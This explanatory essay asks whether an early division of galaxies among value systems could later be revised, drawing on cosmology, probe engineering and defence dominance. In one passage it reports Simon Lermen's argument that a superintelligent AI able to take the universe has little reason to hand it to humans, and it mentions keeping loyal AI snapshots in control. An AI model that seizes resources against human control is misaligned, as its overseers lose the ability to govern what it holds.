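# Whether an early division of cosmic resources among value systems could later be revised

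## What is being divided, and what revising it would require

Spacecraft that leave Earth at close to the speed of light could reach billions of galaxies, and nobody owns any of them. A civilisation that could send out such craft and have them build industry where they arrive would face the question of who may use which stars and for what. Some writers want to settle this before the craft leave, by dividing the stars among people with different ideas of what is worth doing with them. Whoever drew up the division would probably know less about ethics and the cosmos than their descendants, so it is natural to add a promise that the shares can change once people know more. Whether anyone could keep that promise depends partly on physics and partly on who holds power then.

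A *value system* is a moral view, an ideology or any other set of goals for which someone holds and uses resources. A *division* assigns regions, stars or shares of output to parties acting for different value systems. The party that controls a share is its *holder*, which might be a person, a state, a church or an AI system. A division is *provisional* if the people who adopt it say they intend to change it later or set out a procedure for changing it. A *revision order* is a message from a recognised authority that changes who holds a share or how the holder may use it.

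### Why divide early, and why reopen the division

One reason to divide early is to avoid a scramble. If anyone may keep whatever they can grab and defend, each party gains by getting there first. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a worst case in which settlers use up resources pushing more and more probes closer to light speed, and the future goes to value systems concerned with little besides acquiring and consuming. Forethought is unsure how large the waste would be, since nobody knows how quickly a settler could harvest most of a star's energy to accelerate probes. The scramble might also start within the solar system. *How to make the future better* cites the grabbing of unowned resources there as a reason space governance could be important. An agreed division removes much of the incentive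 to be first, and parties may find it easier to agree while none of them knows who will end up strongest.

Uncertainty about ethics is a separate reason to divide resources. On one view, the best use of a galaxy is to run as many happy minds as its energy can support; on another, it is to sustain a modest number of flourishing societies and leave most of the stars alone. Someone who thinks either view could well be right may prefer to give each a share, so that the outcome does not depend entirely on one of them being correct.

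That same doubt is why people would want to reopen the division. If the powers of 1700 had divided the stars, large shares would have gone to holders who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Later generations may learn more about morality, as people since 1700 have about slavery, and more about facts, such as which kinds of artificial system can suffer. Even with a rule that looks as safe as a ban on torture, nobody can yet say exactly what it should cover.

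### What a revision can touch

Unsettled regions are the easiest to reassign, because this only changes who may go there, and no one has to give up anything except an expectation. Regions that someone has settled but hardly used still contain nearly everything they did at the start, but the holder now has machines and perhaps inhabitants there, and may not want to leave. Much of what a holder has already used can't be returned. A star's worth lies mostly in its *free energy*, the energy that can still do useful work, and this is gone for good once it has turned into waste heat. An authority can compensate for that loss only by ordering a transfer from some other share.

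So for a revision to change anything, four conditions have to hold:

1. The order can arrive. It has to reach the holder, or overtake the settlers, in time to matter.
2. The resource is still there.
3. Someone can make the holder comply, or the holder complies willingly.
4. Those able to carry out the revision want to, and still want to when the moment comes.

No model in the literature states these four conditions together. The sections below use them as a checklist, roughly in order. If any one fails, the share stays where it is. The conditions can also hold in one place and fail in another. An order might easily reach a settlement a hundred light-years away when nobody can get its holder to give it up, while a distant galaxy that no one has touched could still be assigned to a new owner if the order arrived in time.

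### The dispute over *AI 2040*

A current version of the argument concerns *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to avoid a race, and humanity delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. The scenario discusses the stars in an epilogue and in a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team took this material out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers would find it too weird to read about what type of auction decides who gets how many galaxies.

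Readers of the epilogue and supplement describe a scheme of tradable claims. Everyone receives tickets, which they may exchange for assets on Earth. One commenter in the forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* estimated that each person's tickets would be worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. According to a critic on LessWrong, the supplement also suggests two ways to slow the process: a waiting period before anyone may sell, which it describes as somewhat paternalistic, and a staged release, with 10% of resources going out now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% to people who behaved altruistically. Rules against slavery and torture bind all holders, and the supplement suggests, in a sentence quoted by Forethought, that AI guardians aboard the probes could stop colonies from seizing what belongs to others.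 The scheme is not a finished blueprint. One of the scenario's authors said in the discussion that they had wanted to sketch something concrete, and that in practice people should mostly hand these problems over to AIs with enough philosophical competence.

The LessWrong critic would consider a future like Plan A lucky, and better than almost anything they expect, but objects that it makes holdings permanent. Because claims trade against Earth assets, the distribution of wealth when advanced AI arrives would carry over to the galaxies. The critic's main argument is that this inequality would affect how long people live. Extra luxury soon stops mattering much to anyone, but a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times the free energy of one, and minds that run on free energy live longer with more of it. A holder with one galaxy would therefore die roughly a thousand times sooner than a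 holder with a thousand. The critic also argues that permanence would do harm before the division, because people who expect to keep forever whatever they hold on a certain date will take reckless risks to hold more by then. By the critic's own account, the supplement also recognizes a version of this danger and warns against letting people expect a division according to bargaining power.

The critic offers two remedies. The first is to make shares inalienable, so that holders could not sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. American law already treats most pension rights this way. The critic contrasts this with the voucher privatisation of post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and control passed to a few people within a decade. The second remedy is to leave most of space unassigned. People would allocate the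 first thousand light-years now and each further shell of a thousand light-years later, through some competition or civic process whose flaws they could correct between rounds.

These remedies affect revisability differently. Inalienable shares stop wealth from reshaping the division, but they also stop a holder who has changed their mind from passing a share to the view they now think right. A sale or gift is the one kind of revision that needs no enforcement. Later shells keep the division open in regions nobody has reached, where revision is easiest. They keep a huge amount open, since a sphere a thousand light-years in radius contains something like ten million of the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars. With probes near light speed, each round would come about a thousand years after the last. One reader objected that people could swamp later rounds by copying themselves or by raising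 offspring loyal to their cause. The critic granted the point and suggested counting all copies of a person as one claimant, which deals with the copies but not so clearly with the offspring.

It's also uncertain how far trading would concentrate the claims. The commenter who put each person's tickets at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe doubted that all the money on Earth could buy out more than a small minority of holders, even holders who cared only a little. That commenter worried about the reverse problem, that large regions would stay with religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another participant answered that the obvious alternative is an all-out war of ideas for the future, that live-and-let-live has outperformed most other settlements between religions, and that no dogma would survive unchanged for more than a few thousand years. A third was less sure that dogmas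 would change, because as soon as a believer can tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful, someone will, and others will copy it to show their loyalty. A bad division would partly correct itself if values drift on their own, but if holders can use AI to freeze their values, an imposed revision may be the only correction available.

Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (2026) attacks the belief that shares in an AI company will one day trade for moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about what superintelligence would do. An AI able to take the universe, he argues, has little reason to hand it to the species that built it. In the replies, a defender agreed that property might not survive but thought its survival was one scenario worth planning for. If AIs end up following their developers' published rules, which include obeying the law, money and ownership may carry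 over into the new order. Lermen's objection is serious, but it applies to any early division, permanent or provisional, because both dividing resources and later revising the division depend on some authority whose assignments hold.

### What the ability to revise is worth

A small example shows how much is at stake. Two value systems each hold half of the available resources. One of them is right, and nobody yet knows which. Let *L* be the chance that people later find out, and *r* the fraction of the mistaken side's half that they can still move when they do. The right view starts with 0.5 of the total. With probability *L* it gains a further 0.5*r*, so its expected share is

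0.5 + 0.5*Lr*.

With an even chance of learning the answer (*L* = 0.5), the expected share is 0.55 if only a fifth of the mistaken half can still be moved (*r* = 0.2), and 0.725 if nine-tenths can. Even if all of it can be moved, the expected share is only 0.75.

The first of the formula's two assumptions is that value rises in proportion to resources, so a second galaxy does as much good as the first. The LessWrong critic's point about years of life supports this for some value systems. But if a few galaxies would satisfy a value system, half the universe is already more than enough, and giving it the rest would add almost nothing.

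The second assumption is that shares move only when people have learned the truth, and only towards the right view. Suppose instead that a revision favours the right view with probability *p* and the mistaken one with probability *q*, and moves the same fraction *r* of the loser's half either way. The expected share becomes 0.5 + 0.5*r*(*p* − *q*). With *r* = 0.9, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.3, this is 0.59, compared with 0.725 under the original assumption. If revision depends only on power, and power does not favour the right view, then *p* equals *q* and the ability to revise does not raise the expected share. Forethought run into the same difficulty with the code that their AI guardians would enforce. If the code is too hard to update, it may close off moral progress, and if it is too easy, rogue actors may alter it for their own ends.

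Splitting the resources in half does not raise the right view's expected share. If a coin toss gave everything to one view, with *L* and *r* unchanged, the expected share would still be 0.5 + 0.5*Lr*. But in a world where revision follows knowledge, the split guarantees the right view at least half, whereas the coin toss might leave it with nothing. The split may also prevent a fight. These are good reasons to divide the resources, but not reasons to expect the division to improve.

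Holding resources back raises the expected share. Suppose a fraction *u* stays unassigned until people either learn the answer or give up and split it evenly. The *r* in the formula then becomes *r* + *u*(1 − *r*). Under the staged release described above, 90% would still be unassigned during the first century. If people learned the answer in that time, even a low *r* of 0.2 would become 0.92, and with *L* = 0.5 the expected share would be 0.73. This assumes that waiting has no downside and that nobody seizes the reserve in the meantime, and both assumptions are doubtful.

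Economists worked out the general idea half a century ago for choices such as whether to dam a valley. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that if development is irreversible and better information is coming, even a planner who is not averse to risk should count the loss of future options against developing now. Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible course too often. In both cases, keeping the option open is valuable only because information may arrive while there is still a choice to make.

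For the stars, that timing is the hard part. *L* should rise as people have longer to think, while *r* falls as settlers spread and use up what they hold. In an invented example, if *L* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.9 early on, the right view's expected share is 0.545. Later, with both at 0.5, it rises to 0.625. Much later, with *L* at 0.9 but *r* down to 0.05, it falls to about 0.52, because people almost certainly know the answer by then but can do very little with it.

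## How far and how fast a revision order can travel

Part of the fall in *r* comes from distance. No order travels faster than light, so a holder a hundred light-years away cannot learn of a decision for at least a century. Space between galaxies also expands while a message is on its way, so a message sent today to a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive.

### The region a message can reach

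The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), worked out what this expansion means for a civilisation that wants to spread as far as physics allows. Distant galaxies are moving away from Earth and one another, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together against the expansion. It binds the Milky Way, the Andromeda galaxy and some fifty smaller galaxies into the Local Group. Everything outside the Local Group is getting farther away.

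Ord assumes the standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM. In this model, *dark energy*, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space, keeps the same density forever and makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the long run, distances between groups of galaxies double about every 12 billion years.

To keep track of galaxies while space stretches, cosmologists use *comoving distance*. They take the actual distance at some time and divide it by the *scale factor* *a*(*t*), the size of space at that time compared with today. A galaxy now ten billion light-years away stays at a comoving distance of roughly ten billion light-years, even after the actual distance has doubled. Light never slows down, but as space stretches it covers fewer comoving light-years per year, 1/*a*(*t*) of them. The farthest a signal leaving now can ever get is therefore a sum over all future time:

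*D* = *c* ∫ d*t* / *a*(*t*), from now to infinity.

If *a* grew slowly enough, this sum would increase without limit. With exponential growth, the later terms shrink so fast that the total approaches a limit of about 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls the sphere of that radius the *affectable universe*. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those that astronomers could in principle observe today. Each year its radius shrinks by about one light-year, and about three more galaxies pass out of reach.

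Even inside the sphere, most orders would take a very long time to arrive. A signal sent now would get to half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The last ones to arrive would be hard to detect. On Ord's figures, an order sent today to a galaxy 16.3 billion light-years away would arrive in about 75 billion years, with its wavelength stretched by a factor of more than eighty.

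### Orders without replies

If the holder has to reply, the order and the reply must together fit into the same 16.5 billion light-years, so the holder can be at most about 8.2 billion light-years away. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so Earth can get replies from only one eighth of the affectable universe, or about 2 billion galaxies. Holders in the rest could receive orders from Earth, but their replies would never reach it.

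No one on Earth would ever see the settlement of a galaxy beyond the halfway distance. Ord points out that an observer who waits forever still sees only the early part of a distant galaxy's history, up to the moment it leaves the affectable universe. For these galaxies, that moment comes before probes from Earth could arrive. An authority on Earth would have to revise shares in them without knowing what anyone had done with those shares, or whether anyone was there.

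Anything like a hearing needs three trips: a proposal goes out, an objection comes back, and a final order goes out. By the same reasoning, a hearing is possible only within a third of the radius, or one twenty-seventh of the volume, which contains roughly 700 million galaxies. This assumes the proposal leaves now, with the settlers. If it leaves later, the region is smaller.

The authority could send branches out with the settlers, and each branch could hear from the holders around it, much as empires relied on governors in distant provinces. But branches far enough apart would have as much trouble communicating with each other as Earth would with the holders.

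Contact between groups of galaxies ends after about 150 billion years. By then light can't cross the growing gap from the Local Group to its nearest neighbour, and other groups become cut off at around the same time. Ord calls the time before this the *era of connection*, when neighbouring groups can still exchange messages hundreds of times, and the time after it the *era of isolation*, when a revision order can come only from inside the group. The Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged by then, so messages within the merged galaxy will be relatively quick, and its inhabitants can keep revising their own arrangements for as long as they survive.

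Ord expects most computation, and most lives, to be possible in the era of isolation, because computing takes less energy in colder surroundings. If so, most of what holders do with their shares could happen after the last outside order arrives.

### Overtaking the probes

An order that arrives before the settlers only has to redirect them, while one that arrives afterwards has to deal with a holder. Suppose probes leave for a destination at distance *d*, travelling at a constant fraction *f* of light speed. The authority changes its mind and sends an order at light speed a time *δ* later. With distances in light-years and times in years, the probes take *d*/*f* and the order gets there after *δ* + *d*. The order arrives first if

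*δ* < *d*(1/*f* − 1).

At *f* = 0.99 the bracket is about 0.0101, so the authority can change its mind for about 1% of the time light takes to make the trip. That is about 37 days for a star 10 light-years away and about 25,000 years for Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light-years away.

By the same formula, for every year an order is delayed, probes travelling at 99% of light speed get another 99 light-years before it catches them. After a one-year delay, they reach every destination within 99 light-years before the order does. After a thousand-year delay, they reach most of the Milky Way first. After a million-year delay, they are first to everything within 99 million light-years, including the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies. But that is less than a millionth of the volume the probes could eventually settle, and the order would still arrive first everywhere else.

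If moral learning takes centuries, it will come too late to redirect settlers before they reach nearby stars, but early enough to redirect those bound for distant galaxies. Unlike distant holders, nearby holders will at least receive a late order soon after they settle, and they can reply to it.

An order that does not overtake the probes usually still reaches their destinations later. Probes at 99% of light speed can travel at most 0.99 × 16.5, or about 16.34 billion light-years. An order sent *δ* years after launch can travel *δ* light-years less than 16.5 billion light-years. Any order sent within about 165 million years of launch therefore reaches every destination of those probes, although it may take almost indefinitely long to reach the most distant ones. If the authority waits a billion years, no order can reach roughly 14% of the volume that the probes can settle.

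Slower probes leave more time:

| Probe speed (share of light speed) | Time to change course, star 10 light-years away | Time to change course, Andromeda | Latest order that reaches every destination | Share of affectable volume the probes can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | 2.5 million years | about 12 billion years | 12.5% |
| 90% | 1.1 years | 280,000 years | about 1.75 billion years | 73% |
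| 99% | 37 days | 25,000 years | 165 million years | 97% |
| 99.9% | 3.7 days | 2,500 years | 16.5 million years | 99.7% |

A modest speed limit seems to be a way to keep a division open with little loss. Slowing from 99.9% to 99% of light speed gives up less than 3% of the affectable volume and makes every window for revision ten times longer. It would also save energy. Ord notes that the energy of a launch rises with the relativistic time dilation factor, which is about three times higher at 99.9% than at 99%. But slowing to 50% gives up seven-eighths of the volume.

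All these pursuit figures are calculated from Ord's distances, with two simplifications. The first concerns *conformal time*, which advances by one year whenever light covers one comoving light-year. Strictly, the formula needs *δ* in conformal time. Conformal time runs at the same rate as ordinary time today, and over 165 million years the two differ by less than 1%, so the figures for short delays use ordinary time. Over a billion years they differ by 3 or 4%, and the 14% figure is corrected for this. Without the correction, it would be nearly 15%.

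The second simplification is that probes keep their speed. A craft that coasts between galaxies slows down because the expansion of space reduces its momentum, and Ord estimates that this could reduce its range by as much as half. To keep its speed, it needs continuous thrust or many shorter trips, accelerating again at the start of each. Coasting and stopping both give an order more time to catch up, so the windows for 99% are, if anything, too short.

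The probe also has to be monitoring for the signal. A signal from home reaches a craft receding at 99% of light speed with its wavelength stretched about fourteen times, and any expansion of space stretches it further. Whether the probe then carries out the order depends on who built it and how.

### The price of not launching

The surest way to keep a share open to revision is to launch nothing towards it, but galaxies move out of reach during the delay. Ord estimates that waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, ten million years 0.2%, a hundred million 2% and a billion 20%. The last figure is rounded up, as his own distances give about 17%. After 10 billion years about 80% are out of reach, and after 150 billion only the Local Group is still reachable. The proportions are nearly the same for any probe speed between 2% and 100% of light speed.

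Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush. A year's delay shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in five billion, so it is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people build, by that proportion. In absolute terms, the loss is still thousands of stars every second.

In the earlier example of two value systems, the right view's expected share of the resources was 0.55 when only a fifth of the mistaken half could still be moved, and 0.75 when all of it could, as is the case if nobody has launched. Waiting a million years to launch barely lowers the 0.75, and waiting a billion years lowers it to about 0.62, which is still better than 0.55. Launching at once would do better here only if waiting put more than a quarter of the galaxies out of range. But this comparison counts only the galaxies lost, not the starlight wasted during the delay, and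 it assumes that every party capable of launching holds back.

Waiting in stages can lose much more reachable volume than waiting once. Suppose probes cross the LessWrong critic's thousand-light-year shells at nearly light speed but stop for a century of debate at every shell, all the way out. They then cover a thousand light-years every 1,100 years, an average of about 91% of light speed, and lose about a quarter of the volume they could have reached. With shells a million light-years thick, stopping for a century at each one loses about 0.03%. The critic's scheme could therefore keep nearly everything open with little loss, provided that the shells get much thicker once settlers leave the galaxy.

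### If dark energy is weakening

The limit of 16.5 billion light-years depends on dark energy staying constant. Ord warns that cosmologists have not settled this, and sorts the alternatives by *w*, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. If *w* lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the limits are roughly similar. If *w* stays above −1/3, the scale factor grows too slowly for the sum above to converge, and a light signal eventually reaches every galaxy. *Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2* (2026) also notes that the boundary exists only in an accelerating universe. If *w* is below −1, the expansion would tear apart galaxies and even atoms within a finite time.

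When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. The main challenge since then has come from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. DESI maps millions of galaxies and measures a preferred spacing between them, which is now about 500 million light-years. The apparent size of this spacing at different distances shows how fast space was expanding at different times. In March 2025, Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* reported signs that dark energy has changed over the past 11 billion years. Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues published the measurements in *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025).

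*Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) puts the strength of the signal between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on which catalogue of supernovae (exploding stars that serve as another measure of distance) the researchers added. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a mismatch of 3σ or more about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually want 5σ before they claim a discovery.

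The strongest of those results has since weakened. After the team behind the supernova catalogue that gave 4.2σ recalibrated it, *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) reported 3.2σ, or odds of about five to one for changing dark energy, which the team calls "only a weak preference". *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) reports 3.2σ and 3.4σ for the two other main catalogues after similar reanalyses. The result therefore no longer depends much on the choice of catalogue, but it is still some way short of a discovery.

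A sceptical review, *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), traces the evidence for changing dark energy mainly to nearby supernovae, and finds little preference for it in the older catalogue once those supernovae are removed. That can't be the whole explanation, because some preference remains without any supernovae. The DESI team's August 2026 analysis, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues), found a preference of 2.7σ using DESI and the cosmic microwave background (radiation left over from the early universe), and 3.2σ with supernovae added.

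The same analysis also contains evidence against changing dark energy. A new, more precise measurement of the expansion in the distant past, from hydrogen that absorbs quasar light, agrees very well with constant dark energy and differs by about 2σ from the prediction for changing dark energy. Another possible explanation for the apparent change is that standard cosmology is slightly wrong about the early universe, in particular the period when the first atoms formed. *Modified recombination or dynamical dark energy (or both)?* (2026) allowed for that and still found a preference for changing dark energy. Opinions differ on how strong the combined evidence is. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

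How far a revision order can travel depends on how dark energy behaves in the future, which no telescope can measure. Most analyses use the formula *w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*), in which *w* changes linearly with *a*, the size of space relative to today. The recalibrated supernova study found *w*₀ = −0.803 and *w*ₐ = −0.72. If this linear trend continues, *w* will rise past −1/3 once space has stretched by about 65%, less than ten billion years from now. The expansion would then stop accelerating, and the affectable universe would no longer have a boundary.

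There is no good reason to trust the line that far. In a similar fit, *w* keeps rising to large positive values, which *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) calls odd and *ΛCDM* (2025) calls surprising. *ΛCDM* also describes an extreme fit to the DESI data alone, in which the universe has already stopped accelerating. Physical models of dark energy give other futures. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) examines one in which the data favour, at 93.8%, a later transition that may end with the universe collapsing, but this percentage holds only if the model is right.

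The overtaking windows of 37 days and 25,000 years hardly depend on how dark energy behaves, because they come from the distance and the speed of the probes. The far limits would change if the acceleration ended for good. An order could eventually reach any holder, and the reply could get back. Groups of galaxies would not become isolated after 150 billion years, and waiting would not put any galaxy permanently out of range.

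The practical gain might be modest. In a universe governed by ordinary matter, light takes roughly eight times as long to cover twice the comoving distance. Ord adds that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reaches the farthest places, and that other civilisations would probably have claimed many of them. If the universe collapsed instead, galaxies would draw together again and messages between them would arrive sooner, but the collapse would set the same final deadline for everyone.

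The next large tests should come in 2027, when the Euclid space telescope's first results on dark energy are due mid-year (Leroy and Escoffier 2026, *Télescope spatial Euclid*) and DESI's full five-year analysis is also expected (Centrum.cz, *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*). For now, the standard limits are the best basis for planning. The hints so far are that dark energy is weakening, so if Ord's figures are wrong, they more likely understate how far an order can travel and overstate how much reach is lost by waiting.

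## Why launched probes and settled systems are hard to redirect

A probe's builders have to decide before launch whether it will receive and follow orders. A civilisation not much more advanced than ours could launch it quickly and with modest resources.

### From one planet to billions of galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could start settling every galaxy within reach. They rely on known physics and assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature, including self-copying organisms and intelligence, and that machines will be able to do any task that anyone can do.

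The project starts on Mercury, where one square kilometre of solar panels powers machines that launch rock into space. Factories in space turn the rock into thin mirrors, which send more power back to Mercury and speed up the digging. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes useful power, a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, half the planet is usable, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place. On those assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The result is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures much of the Sun's output.

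The swarm powers a fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnetic coils, so the probes need no fuel to accelerate. Each probe carries a replicator, which builds copies of itself from material at the destination. Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator's mass at 30 grams, reasoning that an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Nearly all the rest of the probe is the rocket that stops it.

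| Way of stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies reached | Probes launched | Time to power the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No main rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

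In the last row, the expansion of space slows the probes, which works only for very distant galaxies. The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because Armstrong and Sandberg include only bright galaxies and let the probes lose speed as space expands. The launch times assume that the launcher gets the swarm's entire output. With a 500-tonne replicator, which Armstrong and Sandberg treat as an upper limit, the launch would take about 750 to 11,400 years.

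They consider the figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space held ten times as many large dust grains as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. The energy estimate seems more reliable. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of light speed is less than the Sun puts out in a minute.

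### The few points where anyone could intervene

When a probe arrives, it lands on an asteroid or planet, builds collectors and a launcher, and sends copies to the galaxy's other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the copies to leave at almost the same time and fly straight to their targets, so two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star. The expansion therefore involves very few decisions. People decide whether to build the swarm, what instructions to give the replicators, and when to launch. The next chances to change course come when a replicator lands and when it is ready to launch its own copies, but by then a machine is following instructions that may be billions of years old.

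Probes of this design seem nearly impossible to recall in flight. To avoid dust, each probe folds to a cross-section of one square centimetre while it coasts, which leaves little room for an antenna. It probably cannot receive an order until it has landed and built a receiver. Overtaking the probes would then help only if they were programmed to check for new orders before they start copying themselves.

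Spare probes also make a recall harder, because it has to stop every probe that survives the trip, and any one of them can settle a galaxy alone. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan sends 40 probes to every galaxy at 99% of light speed, because dust destroys many on the way. By their formula, only one or two of the 40 reach the farthest galaxies, but about seven survive to half that distance, and nearly all reach the closest galaxies. Even with one survivor per galaxy, a recall that misses one probe in a thousand leaves about four million galaxies settled.

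A division could tolerate missing 0.1% of the probes, because the other 99.9% would still have changed hands. The missed probes would be a more serious problem if they went on to settle galaxies that now belonged to someone else. The failures would also be more serious if they had a common cause. This is likely among copies of a single design, because a flaw that made one probe unresponsive to orders would be present in all of them.

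Before the onward launch, an order only has to reach a few landing sites in each galaxy. This stage lasts about three decades if building a swarm takes as long there as at Mercury. After the launch, there could eventually be some 4 × 10²⁰ settlements to reach, if each of 4.1 billion galaxies has around a hundred billion stars.

### Instructions that never change

Radiation and wear damage any storage medium over millions of years, but a probe can carry several copies of its instructions and use them to repair one another. Suppose it compares the copies once a year and resets every bit to the majority value. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping during the year, then with three copies the chance that the majority is wrong about a given bit is about three in a trillion per year, since two copies of that bit have to flip in the same year. With eleven copies, six have to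 flip, and the chance falls to about 5 in 10³⁴.

Suppose the instructions are 10¹⁵ bits long, slightly more than the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain. With eleven copies, the chance that even one bit is wrong after ten billion years is about one in 200 million. At the density of DNA, the eleven copies would weigh about a hundredth of a milligram in total. The flip rate is invented, but a higher one would only require more copies. A fault in the machinery that compares the copies is a more serious worry, because it could corrupt all of them at once. A probe that coasts without power also can't repair anything until it arrives.

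Storing the text perfectly does not guarantee that a machine able to learn will keep following it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest keeping a snapshot of a loyal AI system and regularly replacing the working AIs with fresh copies of it. Limiting the number of generations also helps. Armstrong and Sandberg contrast their plan with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which settlers spread from star to star and, over many generations, evolve towards expanding as fast as possible. Their plan has only two or three generations, which leaves much less opportunity for such evolution, and they think a single civilisation could keep its goals the same across all its colonies.

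Whether a launched probe can be redirected depends on how its builders programmed it. They could program it to build a receiver, wait before copying itself, and follow any order that carries the right cryptographic signature. It would then still do so billions of years later. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, describes a similar design, in which the probes' robots build an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. If the builders leave this capability out, nobody can add it from a distance, because the process that repairs damage also undoes changes from outside. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the possibility that a single decision-maker sets the probes' programming permanently.

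Building in a procedure for redirecting probes also creates problems. Whoever holds the signing key must survive and remain someone that those holding the resources ought to obey. Anyone who stole the key could redirect every probe at once. The builders must also decide what a probe does when no order arrives. If it goes ahead, a lost signal has the same effect as permission, but if it waits, a lost signal could leave a galaxy empty forever.

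### Why a star may be easier to hold than to take

If an order arrives and the holder refuses it, the authority has to consider force. Its chances of success depend on *defence dominance*, a state of technology in which holding a territory takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Such periods have ended on Earth. MacAskill cites castles and trench warfare, which favoured defenders until attackers found new weapons. He suggests that settling space could make the defender's advantage permanent. Whoever was most powerful when settlement began could then keep that power indefinitely. Holders might later sell or give away stars, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the first distribution.

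MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems favour the defender, though he isn't confident. He gives his reasons in a note in *Better Futures* (2025). An attacker has to move resources across many light-years, probably in full view. It has to aim using old information, while the defender can keep moving things around at random. The defender can also surround its star with dust, which is deadly to fast-moving craft. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits a craft travelling at 99% of light speed with the energy of a grenade. The defender can also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for.

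The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a longer case in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, while warning that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong on specifics. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), he points out that invading ships have to slow down on arrival. They must carry the fuel for this, and the launcher must accelerate that fuel as well, while the defender builds its forces from material already there. By Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers, a probe that uses an antimatter rocket to stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed has to weigh 3.2 kg at launch, over a hundred times as much. To stop the same 30 grams from half of light speed with a fission rocket, it has to weigh 31 tonnes, about a million times as much.

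The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who retells Millidge's argument, adds that braking ships produce a bright exhaust that is visible for thousands of years. But an attacker can also use weapons that never slow down. A one-kilogram projectile at 99% of light speed carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, and the launcher in the table's last row could fire 165 billion of them in 24 minutes. In Wiblin's account, Millidge answers that the defender needs only to push a projectile slightly off course. Lasers near the target can do this with far less energy than the launch took, if the defender sees the projectile coming.

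A defender that notices the launch gets a warning as long as the window for overtaking a probe on the same trip. That is over 250,000 years for a projectile fired from Andromeda at 90% of light speed, but only 37 days for one fired at 99% from a star ten light-years away. At the shorter distance, the attacker's information about its target is also much more recent, about 20 years old at impact instead of five million. Millidge's argument concerns war between whole galaxies and grows stronger with distance, so it gives less assurance about neighbouring stars, which are also the ones a revision order can reach soonest.

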